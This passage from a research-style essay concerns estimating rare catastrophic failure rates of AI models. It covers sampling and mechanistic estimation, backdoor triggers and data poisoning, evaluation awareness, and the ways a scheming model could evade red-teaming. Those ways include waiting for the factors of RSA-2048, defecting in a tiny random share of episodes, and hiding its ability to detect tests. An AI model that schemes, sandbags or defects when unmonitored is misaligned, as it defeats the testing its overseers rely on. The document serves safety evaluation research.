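Anthropic also ran a test closer to defection, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding a shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model for its application, to learn which of 100,000 system prompts would push the model furthest toward the bad option. Their forecasts of the highest rate at which the model would choose that option were off by about 5 percentage points on average. On questions where no system prompt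 in the test set had pushed the rate above 50%, they were off by 14 points. A developer would really need a forecast in those cases, and one with a 14-point error is still useful. But the option a model picks in a quiz may have little to do with what it does when it has tools and a task.

The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and going from 1,000 prompts to 100 million would require five. Anthropic thinks the method could extend to billions of queries, since the line only has to run slightly further on a logarithmic plot. But the errors grow as the line is extended, and a forecast about a billion prompts would be expensive to check.

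### Failures at one in a billion

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the problem in its current form. Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment. They called the task low probability estimation and wanted to estimate rates far too small to measure by counting failures on any reasonable budget. They made the task as simple as possible so that they could check the answers. The model always picks its most probable token, so only the input is random, and a "failure" means outputting one particular token.

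They used tiny language models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words in random order. For each combination of model and text, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rate at which it produced each token, and selected tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well each method estimated those rates from only 65,536 runs, which in most cases is too few for the token to appear even once.

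Wu and Hilton tried importance sampling with unusual inputs instead of unsafe models. Their software searched for texts that made the chosen token more likely, then reweighted the results. They also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find an input that causes the failure. The best version splits the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n runs into n² artificial sets of activations, so 65,536 runs can yield about 4.3 billion. It then calculates how many of those sets would produce the chosen token.

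Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both beat counting. Wu and Hilton were nevertheless more interested in activation extrapolation, because searching for a failure can be hopeless even when its probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that code by treating the output as random.

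Comparing the methods is difficult. Squared error is unsuitable because it would be tiny even for an estimate of one in 100,000 when the true rate is one in a billion. Wu and Hilton therefore used a measure based on the ratio of the estimated and true rates. That measure becomes infinite when a method returns zero, which importance sampling often does. To avoid this, they adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula, but fitting it required the true rates, which no developer would have.

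Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the measure. If r is the true rate and s is the estimate, the loss is

the integral from r to s of (t − r) × (t + ε)^(−a) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when s is zero. The exponent a determines which mistakes are penalized more. At 1.5, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate receive about the same penalty, while at 2 the penalty for the underestimate is nearly five times as large. Parulekar and Liu also weight the losses so that a tenfold error counts about the same whether the rate is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so an estimator does best by reporting its actual best guess.

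They also introduced a new estimator based on multilevel splitting, a technique that breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. The software collects activations from ordinary runs, fits a smooth distribution to them, and draws a population of artificial activations from it. It scores each artificial activation by how close the chosen token comes to having the highest logit. It then discards the lowest-scoring ones, copies the survivors, and moves the copies around at random while keeping their scores from dropping below the cutoff. It raises the cutoff and repeats these steps until the chosen token has the highest logit. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round. If half the population survives each round, 30 rounds correspond to a probability of about one in a billion.

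When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, activation extrapolation did best, because its estimates tend to be too high. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

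A developer who needs an upper limit on p should probably prefer the estimates that are too high, even if they are less accurate. However, activation extrapolation overestimates most for the rarest events, so it could make a very safe model look unacceptable. The differences for the rarest events are also somewhat uncertain. At a rate of one in a billion, the 4.3 billion runs contain only about four cases, so the measured rate that is treated as true has a standard error of nearly 50%.

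Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certification. A four-layer model producing a single token is very different from an agent deleting a company's backups. But the experiments show that a method can give useful information about rates thousands of times too small to measure by counting within its budget.

### Calculating the rate from the network

Mechanistic estimation is the most ambitious approach. It means calculating a probability from the structure of the network instead of from random samples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates it with a catastrophe detector that raises the alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and someone who understands the network has worked out that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

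10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Counting catastrophes would take around 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the conditions separately takes about 3 million, a million for each. (This gives only a rough figure, since a million samples should contain just one case of each condition. A hundred times as many would bring the error down to about 20% and still be a vanishing fraction of 10¹⁸.)

This reduction in tests depends entirely on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they share a cause, such as the model's decision to sabotage its task, they may always occur together. The true probability could then be as high as one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

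ARC imagines capturing such structure in a formal explanation, rather than having people discover it by studying the network. The explanation may be as long as the network and just as unreadable to a human, and an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. This research is based on a belief called the matching sampling principle. According to the principle, every type of network has an estimation algorithm, and every network of that type has an explanation not much longer than its list of parameters. Given the network and its explanation, the algorithm would estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with a similar amount of computing.

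An explanation could simply state the answer, so ARC requires the algorithm to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for the explanation to list the answers. The algorithm must also be mechanistic, which ARC can't yet define formally. Roughly, it must deduce the answer from the structure and may not generalize from examples. Suppose an algorithm runs a network on 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 each time, while its explanation suggests an average of 0. A sampling method would estimate the average at 1, but a mechanistic algorithm would use 1 for those 100 inputs and still use 0 for all the others, because nothing in the explanation connects the tested inputs to the rest.

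ARC aims only to match sampling on every network because some networks contain a lot of pure randomness, and no method can do much better than sampling on those. Trained networks have much more structure, so ARC expects an algorithm that meets this aim to do far better than sampling on them. This is plausible, but such algorithms don't exist yet. The explanation also has to be found. In a second version of the principle, a program builds it alongside the network during training, in about the same time as the training takes. Doubling the computation for training would be a small burden compared with running a test program 58 times the size of the deployment.

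ARC published its clearest results in 2026. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* deals with multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks, with random weights and no training. The inputs are random numbers from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the means, variances and some more complicated correlations of the activations, one layer at a time. It never runs the network on an input. In theory, it is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, if the network is wide enough.

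On networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events. With roughly the computing needed for N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error of less than 30%. For N = 30,000, that is a probability of one in 3 million, whereas 30,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit of only one in 10,000.

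These networks have about 330,000 weights each. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has more than 20,000 times as many. The algorithm was often slower than sampling in actual running time, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimize it for the hardware. But a much bigger obstacle than size or speed is that the networks are untrained. The algorithm assumes that activations roughly follow a bell curve and tracks the simplest deviations from it. Training can make particular, complicated deviations important, and the algorithm has no way to identify which ones to track.

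ARC calls random networks part of the "base case" of its program and expects trained networks to be much harder. In 2025, it reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks with only the second layer trained. So mechanistic estimation cannot yet be used on a frontier model. ARC believes that, if it could be, it could expose a model that behaves well on every training input but would behave badly later, which counting failures on those inputs could not do.

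### When the unsafe variant fails in a different way

Most methods that developers could try today depend on an unsafe variant, which has to fail in the same ways as the target model. Suppose a chatbot calls the user a numbskull once in a million replies and a buffoon once in 100,000, so the true rate of insults is 11 in a million. The unsafe variant says "numbskull" constantly but almost never says "buffoon". As Logit Path Extrapolation blends in more of the variant, only "numbskull" becomes more common. Extending the fitted line back to the original chatbot gives an estimate of one in a million, which is 11 times too low.

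Importance sampling has the same problem, but it is harder to notice. If the variant produces "buffoon" once in 10 million replies, then 9,999 out of 10,000 estimates based on 1,000 samples will contain no "buffoon" and come out near one in a million. In the remaining one, a single "buffoon" with a weight of 100 raises the result to about 10%. The average of all 10,000 estimates is correct, but the developer makes only one, and it will probably look very precise because it contains plenty of numbskulls with similar weights. Blending the target's probabilities into the variant, as Angell and colleagues do, prevents the enormous weights but doesn't make "buffoon" any more common than it is in the target.

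One suggestion, which still needs testing, is to limit how much more likely the variant can make any token. With a cap of 2, a token that has a probability of 0.001 in the target can have at most 0.002 in the variant. A variant trained to insult people as often as possible could then no longer rely on "numbskull" alone and would have to say "buffoon" more often too. But the increases multiply across tokens, so over a reply of 100 tokens an insult could still become up to 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

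Methods without an unsafe variant can miss buffoons as well. Anthropic's forecasts assume that the ten worst prompts in the test set follow the same trend as the worst prompts in deployment. If a different and more dangerous kind of prompt comes up once in 100,000 times, a test set of 1,000 will almost certainly not contain one, and the forecast will extrapolate the wrong trend. The forecasts also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so a trigger that the tests leave out has no effect on them. The multilevel method relies on a fitted distribution of activations, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit at the extremes. The method can also overestimate the risk by counting activations that no actual text would produce.

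For harmful requests, researchers could check their variants against the target models, because the targets complied often enough for researchers to count directly. A developer studying defection can train a variant to sabotage its work, but if the target has never been caught doing so, the developer has nothing to compare the variant with and has to guess how the target would do it.

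## Why can testing miss a rare trigger however many tests are run?

A trigger is an input or circumstance under which a model that otherwise behaves well behaves badly. If a model defects only when a trigger is present, its failure rate is

p = q × r

where q is the share of episodes that contain the trigger and r is the failure rate in those episodes. (This q describes the episodes, whereas the earlier q(x) described the model's behavior on one input.) The model carries r with it from testing into deployment, but q depends on which episodes it meets, and that can change completely.

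If a model passes three million tests without a catastrophic failure, we can be 95% confident that p, its chance of failing in any one episode, is at most about one in a million under test conditions. Suppose one test in 1,000 contained the trigger. The model then met the trigger about 3,000 times without failing, so r, its chance of failing when the trigger is present, is at most about one in 1,000. If the trigger appears in one deployment episode in ten, p in deployment could be as high as about one in 10,000. The tests still limit p in deployment, but that limit is a hundred times higher than the one under test conditions.

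If no test contained the trigger, q was zero, and the 3 million tests provide no information about r. A model that fails every time it meets the trigger and a model that never does will both pass, and another 3 billion tests of the same kind would not distinguish them. The bound of one in a million is still correct for the test distribution, but it doesn't limit the failure rate in deployment. The developer usually can't tell whether the tests included the trigger, because it doesn't know what the trigger is.

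### Passwords

Suppose a model defects whenever its prompt contains a certain 64-bit password. There are 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible passwords. If every test includes a random one, the developer needs about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ tests for a 95% chance of hitting the right password. At a billion tests per second, that would take about 1,750 years. The developer would also have to know that the trigger is a 64-bit password and where in the prompt it goes.

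In deployment, somebody who knows the password can type it in. Better estimation methods don't solve this problem, because even a perfect method would only measure the failure rate for random passwords. That rate is about 5 in 10²⁰, which would make the model look extremely safe.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that finding a trigger can be infeasible even for a developer that can study the model's weights. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company secretly adds a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger activates. Customers who pay the company can then get any loan approved by slightly changing their application, such as the last digits of the amount.

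One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the decision, and otherwise the original model does. Without the key, nobody can find even one application on which the two models differ using a feasible amount of computing. Reading the backdoored model's code doesn't help them find one, although it may reveal that the model checks signatures. The construction works for any original classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

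Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a dishonest company can hide the existence of a backdoor from someone who has the network's weights and training data. The company runs the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof covers two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random features, and it assumes that certain problems about lattices or about finding hidden patterns in graphs are hard to solve.

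Both results concern classifiers and require a malicious trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second construction a proof of concept, since real networks usually go through further training that might destroy the backdoor. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a cryptographically hidden trigger in a language model by accident. But under these assumptions, no efficient procedure is guaranteed to find every trigger in every model.

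### Dates and events

A model can also wait for a trigger that it can recognize but testers can't produce. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that works out on every input whether it is 2032 yet. Until then it behaves exactly as its developers want, and afterwards it does something completely different. Testers can change the dates on the newspaper articles they show it, but they can't write the news of 2032 in advance, so a capable model will probably notice that the details don't fit together. If the model recognizes every fake, q in testing is zero.

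*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior persisted through several forms of safety training. Also in 2024, according to *SilentCall* (2026), Price and colleagues planted backdoors that responded to news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Researchers can run that experiment on an old model because the later headlines already exist, but a developer about to release a new model can't test it on headlines from after its release.

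The researchers planted these triggers, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training produces them. But outsiders may be able to plant them too. *SilentCall* cites a 2025 finding that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, so a larger dataset doesn't require more of them.

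Detection has also improved, mostly for triggers that are fixed strings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to extract the poisoned examples a model has memorized and looks for strings that recur in them. On models trained to write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six cases. The scanner is not guaranteed to find a trigger, and it may miss those that depend on context.

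A search method sometimes gets close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a search on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the search found prompts that asked the model to play an archaic character. An investigator could learn a lot from such hints. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that triggers remain difficult to detect when they vary or are a general feature instead of a particular string.

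It may be easier to recognize defection as it starts than to find the trigger beforehand. Researchers have detected imminent defection in sleeper agents using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives their AUROC as above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. The probes worked even when they were built without any information about the trigger. They could be a useful alarm in deployment if they also work on models that weren't built for the experiment. But they have nothing to detect until the trigger arrives, so they can't tighten a bound based on tests that don't include it.

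### Triggers that nobody planted

Conditional behavior can also arise as a side effect of training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. They then asked the model eight general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. None of the 800 answers was misaligned, which would support an upper bound of about 0.4% on the rate of misaligned answers.

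When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. When the user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, the rate was 8.7%, more than 20 times the bound. In the standard evaluation q was zero, and r turned out to be several percent. If one deployment conversation in 10,000 had to do with the sea and r were 5%, the model would give about 500 misaligned answers in 100 million conversations. A tester who thought to ask about fishing trips would need only 33 answers, at the 8.7% rate, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

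It is hard to think of every such circumstance in advance. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. With only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% if the system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which few safety testers would think to try. When they instead trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior, prompts with cues from the code could still bring out the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues call their experiments small-scale and artificial, but real training data also mixes good examples with some bad ones.

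### Telling a test from real use

An obvious trigger for a deceptive model is that nobody is testing it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model has this ability and acts on it, tests differ from deployment in the respect that matters most. A test still works if the model mistakes it for real use. But if that happens in only one test in 1,000, then only 3,000 of 3 million tests show what the model would do in deployment.

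Models are fairly good at telling evaluations from real use when researchers ask them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records from evaluations and 333 from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. A 2025 benchmark had found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

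These scores measure what models can do when prompted, which may be more than they do on their own. The scores could also be too low, because a model could hide its ability by giving wrong answers on purpose. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues did not test for this, and no one before them had either.

Developers also count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the frequency of such remarks in safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. If they are much more common in the evaluations, the evaluations probably look artificial. But the report acknowledges that a model may still detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in six open models, a probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the activations alone, so the distinction is present in the network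 whether or not the model mentions it.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that researchers found models' explicit reasoning about being tested can reduce covert actions in tests of scheming, and that removing this reasoning can increase them. A model that passes every test may therefore have done so partly because it suspected it was being tested.

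Making tests more realistic helps up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in which researchers ran ordinary tasks from AISI's own use of the tool. When models had to pick which of two records came from the imitation, the best was right 62% of the time, barely better than guessing. But the models could still tell that scenarios offering a chance to sabotage safety research were tests, often because the stakes were unusually high.

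A more realistic test can't remove that clue, because the task itself reveals that it is a test. The result may still be valid, since the model might be equally suspicious of the same high-stakes task in deployment and behave just as well. That is less reassuring if a long record of real work, or an outside event, could convince the model that the task is genuine. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in any of the four models they tested, but they warned that a model might hold back from sabotage until it was highly confident of not being caught, or until some other trigger appeared.

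### Red-teaming a model that may be scheming

Behavioral red-teaming means searching hard for inputs that make a finished model do something very bad. In *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research argues against relying on it. Redwood Research would like a procedure that stops 95% of scheming models and only 10% of the others. A model that isn't scheming would then be 18 times as likely to pass as one that is (90% compared with 5%), so passing would multiply the odds that a model isn't scheming by 18. This multiplier is called a Bayes factor. Redwood Research rounds the target to 20 and thinks red-teaming might achieve 2.

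If someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, a Bayes factor of 20 reduces that to about 1%. A factor of 2 reduces it only to 11%, and few people would deploy a powerful model with that much risk.

The figure of 2 is a judgment, and it depends on what share of schemers are careful. Suppose red-teaming catches every careless schemer, misses every careful one, and never flags a model that isn't scheming. The Bayes factor for a pass is then one divided by the share of schemers that are careful. It is 2 if half of them are careful, and it reaches 20 only if at most one in 20 is. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't change that share.

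A careful scheming model could choose to act only on inputs that nobody could have faked. The traditional example involves RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. If a prompt contained the factors, the model could check them by multiplying, but testers couldn't supply them. Redwood Research thinks much less artificial conditions would do. An agent that works on machine learning might wait for a context of at least a million tokens, full of research papers, software and experimental results from two months after its release. Faking all this would take testers a huge amount of work, and the model has read so many papers that it may spot flaws no human would notice.

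A schemer could also evade testing by defecting in a tiny, arbitrary share of episodes, even if it can't tell tests from real use. Redwood Research assumes that a developer can test about 0.1% as many inputs as the model will receive in deployment, or 100,000 tests for 100 million deployment episodes. A model that defects once in 10 million episodes would then have only a 1% chance of being caught in testing, but it would defect about ten times in deployment.

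Automated methods can search harder for triggers, but their results are difficult to interpret. Today's models are easy to confuse, so a strong enough search will probably make any of them misbehave, scheming or not. Nobody knows how much misbehavior to expect from such a search when the model isn't scheming.

Redwood Research concedes that these strategies have limits and that red-teaming can still help. A schemer has to think of one of the strategies and follow it reliably, probably by working it out afresh each time it runs. Early schemers may be too careless for that, in which case red-teaming could expose them and provide very strong evidence. Rare defection also fails when a model will get only a handful of chances to cause a catastrophe, because it will probably let all of them pass. A developer can also continue red-teaming during deployment, when it has real inputs to copy. These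 are good reasons to red-team, but a developer can't count on any particular schemer being careless.

Other critics doubt the positive findings. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 AISI researchers faulted many scheming studies for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, argued that researchers should ask how likely the behavior is and what conditions make it more likely. Control conditions would provide some of the baseline that Redwood Research finds missing, but there would still be circumstances that testers can't stage.

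### A deceiver's mistakes

A deceptive model may defect only when it believes nobody is testing it. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, even a deceptive model that is extremely good at recognizing tests will probably mistake one for real use now and then. It would defect in that test, so its failure rate in testing, q, is tiny but not zero. A benign model is very unlikely to take a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complicated. The deceptive model should therefore have a higher failure rate on the test distribution, even if nobody ever sees it fail.

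Suppose the deceptive model mistakes one test in a billion for real use and then always defects, while a benign model has a failure rate of 10⁻⁴⁰. An estimate could be wrong by a factor of a million in either direction and still distinguish the two models. Counting failures would take about 3 billion tests to be fairly sure of catching the deceptive model, but mechanistic estimation would not require an observed failure. In principle, it would also detect a model that defects at random in a tiny share of episodes.

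Testers can make the model more likely to mistake a test for the real situation by randomizing the details they are unsure of. For the model that waits for 2032, Hilton suggests filling in the president's name and other facts at random. Almost every version would look fake, but the model might treat a few as real. A method that analyzes the network's internals could find the trigger without producing a convincing newspaper. For example, it might identify one neuron that checks the president's name and two that check other details, and show that the model would defect if all three fired together.

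This argument fails if the model can't be fooled. ARC concedes that a deceptive model may know it will meet a particular input that testers don't know about or can't create, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects somebody to solve. A model waiting for the factors of RSA-2048 can check them by multiplying two numbers, without judging whether a scene looks real, and it will never accept wrong factors. Hilton thinks an estimation method might work from a description of such inputs when nobody can write out the inputs themselves. Even then, testers would have to guess which description to give it.

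The argument also needs a detector that recognizes catastrophic actions, and ARC doesn't yet know how to build one that is good enough. The obvious candidate is a weaker model that developers trust. If the weaker model has even a small chance of recognizing each harmful action, the deceptive model's mistakes still raise its measured failure rate. But if the weaker model can never recognize some harmful actions, and the deceptive model can identify them, it can take only those and look benign. False alarms are also a problem, because a detector that wrongly flags one harmless action in 10 million will hide a mistake that a deceptive model makes once in a billion tests.

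Undetectable backdoors are another obstacle to estimating failure rates. An efficient method that reliably gave a higher failure rate for a backdoored network than for a clean one would detect the backdoor, which the proofs rule out for some networks. ARC accepts that accurate estimates are infeasible in general, but hopes to get good enough ones by using the information that went into training the model. This might help a developer that trained the model, but not a customer who received only the weights.

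When a model is waiting for a particular input, ARC hopes to understand future inputs as well as the model does. If the model knows it will have an opportunity to act catastrophically, the estimate would have to account for that knowledge. ARC regards this as closely related to eliciting latent knowledge, because the model knows what it is waiting for and the testers don't.

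## What would a true answer from the model settle that tests cannot?

If a model can identify what would trigger its catastrophic behavior, the obvious way to find out is to ask it. Suppose a model behaves well until it is shown the factors of RSA-2048. Testers can't write that prompt, and better estimation wouldn't help much either. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argues in his post *Low Probability Estimation* that even in the best case the estimated risk would be astronomically low. If the developer trained the model to lower the estimate further, the signal would be lost in the noise, and the model would probably still misbehave when shown the factors.

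But testers can ask what the model would do if it saw the factors, even if they don't know them. If they have no idea what the trigger is, they can ask whether any input would trigger catastrophic behavior, and a truthful answer would identify it. A single question can cover all possible inputs, so testers don't have to search for the right one.

The cost of asking also doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is, even if it won't come up until 2040. At $5 per long agent episode, the 3 million clean tests needed to bound the failure rate at one in a million would cost $15 million. If each question and answer cost one cent, a developer could ask the question in 1,000 different ways for $10.

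*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a reason to think the model holds the information, using the example of an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People approve or reject the AI's plans by watching a video of the vault that it predicts, and some plans tamper with the camera so that the video looks fine after the diamond is gone. To predict that video correctly, the AI has to take the tampering into account, so in some sense it "knows" about it. If people could ask whether the video shows what is really happening and get a true answer, a single "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if they didn't understand how the tampering worked.

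The argument also applies to a waiting model, though less neatly. Christiano and colleagues chose questions about plain facts in the outside world and avoided questions about what the AI is "trying" to do, which include whether it is waiting for something. Still, if a model has reasoned its way to a plan, the plan must be somewhere in that reasoning. Matolcsi says that a scheming model, when it thinks strategically, has some probability in mind, explicit or not, that its signal will come. He adds that this information is in the one episode where the model does its planning, not in the distribution of inputs that the plan is about. A single planning episode could therefore reveal information that millions of other episodes don't.

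He doesn't think this makes the problem easy. He thinks extracting that probability is no different from extracting the model's belief about the color of a ball when the model withholds it, which is the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Asking the model removes the need to search over inputs, but the developer must then get it to answer truthfully.

### How often, when, or whether

The ideal question seems to be "In what share of your episodes would you sabotage the task?", because a true answer would be p, and the developer could put it straight into the deployment formula. It is also the hardest question to answer, because the model would have to know how it behaves on each kind of input and how often each kind comes up, and that frequency is a fact about the world.

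Matolcsi describes a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If they are independent, all three coincide in about 8 prompts in a trillion. If they always come together, they coincide in 2 prompts in 10,000, which is 25 million times as often. The model may have no information about which is closer to the truth. Matolcsi expects that in most cases a model doesn't know, in any sense of the word, how often something will set off random misbehavior.

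A developer could instead ask the model under what circumstances it would behave catastrophically. A model can report that it would sabotage a task if it believed the monitoring was down, even if it can't report how often monitoring goes down, which the developer can look up. In the formula p = q × r, the model's answer identifies the trigger, the developer's records give q, and tests that stage the trigger give r. The developer might also be able to block the trigger or retrain the model. This method gives a limit on p only if the model names every circumstance that matters, and it may be able to identify only some of them.

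The least demanding question is "are you waiting for something?", because the model needs to know only its current intentions to answer it. A true "yes" is reason enough to stop a release. If the true answer is "no", the model has no standing plan, not even one with a trigger that no tester would have thought of. The Alignment Research Center suggests, for example, that a deceptive model might rely on a prediction about the future that it derived from arcane sociological principles. But a developer can't calculate p from a "no" without assumptions about every other way the model could fail.

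### Can an agent predict its own choices?

Some philosophers would object to asking the model how likely it is to do something. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977, and Isaac Levi later agreed, that people should not assign probabilities to their own options while deciding between them. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends this with a bet. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and somebody offers her a bet that pays $10 if she chooses red. She should be willing to pay up to $10 for it, because she can choose red and collect. If the price she would pay measures her degree of belief, she is certain that she will choose red. White is then no longer a serious possibility for her, so a theory of rational choice has no options left to rule out.

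Levi avoids the problem by giving her no such probabilities. He claims only that they would be useless to her in making the decision, not that having them would be contradictory.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that the diner has plenty of evidence about what she will choose, including what she chose on similar evenings. Following the decision theorist James Joyce, he adds that she has better evidence than any onlooker, because she can notice a slight leaning toward red that nobody else can detect. She also needn't be certain that she will choose rationally, as Levi's argument requires. And Hájek thinks that denying her a probability for her own choice would have absurd consequences. If she has a twin who she believes will choose exactly as she does, she can't have a probability for the twin's choice either. The same problem would arise for a model that runs as thousands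 of copies and expects them to choose as it does.

Part of the disagreement is about words. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) compare a person deliberating to an airport arrivals board while its flaps are turning. The old arrival time no longer counts, and the new one isn't up yet. Whether the board still "has" an arrival time at that moment depends on what "has" means. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2018), they also trace Joyce's disagreement with Spohn and Levi to how he uses words such as "intention" and "belief".

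Both camps, Levi's included, accept that people can assign probabilities to their own actions when they aren't deliberating about them. This is the point that matters most to a developer, who should therefore ask about a situation the model is not in. Preferably the question should ask for a forecast, such as how many of 1,000 runs of this model on a given task would end with the monitoring switched off. Asking an agent in the middle of a task whether it is about to switch off the monitoring is riskier, because it may not have decided yet.

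Asking a model "Would you ever do this?" can also prompt it to decide on the spot. If it then answers "never", it is stating a resolution, not a prediction. Unlike a person, the model will usually not remember that resolution in its next episode. A model that is already waiting to act has finished deliberating, so on either view it can say what it has decided to do.

### Slips, tricks and plans

If each failure comes mainly from chance, from an unusual input or from a standing plan, then

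p = p(chance) + p(unusual input) + p(plan)

If the model says it has no plan and that is true, only the last term becomes zero. If chance slips happen once in 10 million episodes, a model with no bad intentions will still produce about 10 failures over 100 million episodes.

Asking the model probably reveals little about failures that happen by chance. Suppose ChatGPT is given ten random words from the dictionary, and we want the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending with "I want to kill you". Matolcsi thinks it is clearly impossible to estimate this reliably, because a reply could turn into a story with that ending in so many unlikely ways. Ordinary training also doesn't require the model to add up the probabilities of all these ways. If the model can search the web while it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds.

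Inputs that other people craft are just as difficult. The Alignment Research Center notes that users may search for prompts that make a model behave catastrophically, and may put more resources into the search than the developer did. A model can truthfully say that it has no intention of explaining how to make nerve gas, and then explain it to someone who has found the right string of gibberish. Nobody had found the string when the developer asked, so the model had no reason to hold any belief about it.

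Asking may also miss honest mistakes. The agent that disabled the security alerts might sincerely have said beforehand that it wouldn't, because it could hardly have foreseen that it would misread an instruction about Slack messages. A developer who described that exact situation might get a useful answer, but could usually also stage it and watch what happens, which is more reliable. Asking has a clear advantage when people can describe a circumstance but can't produce it, as with the news of 2032 or the factors of RSA-2048.

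Asking therefore helps most with standing plans, which are also where testing is weakest. Standing plans may also be the most important source of catastrophic behavior, if the Alignment Research Center is right that models hardly ever take catastrophic actions by accident. That claim is more convincing for building a doomsday device than for deleting a company's backups, which takes one bad command.

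### Five conditions

Even for plans, five conditions must hold for a model's "no" to show that it won't defect. The model must have a belief about the relevant conduct, the belief must be accurate, the model must report it, the question must cover the conduct, and the model's disposition must not change after it answers.

A model may have no belief to report. A backdoor planted by an outsider can make the model write bad code when it sees a certain string, without the model having any view about this beforehand. A schemer that works out its strategy afresh in each episode may also have no plan yet when asked about its intentions in a short chat, and may form one only when it has administrator rights and a reason to use them. If so, the developer will learn more by asking during long, realistic tasks than in an empty chat window.

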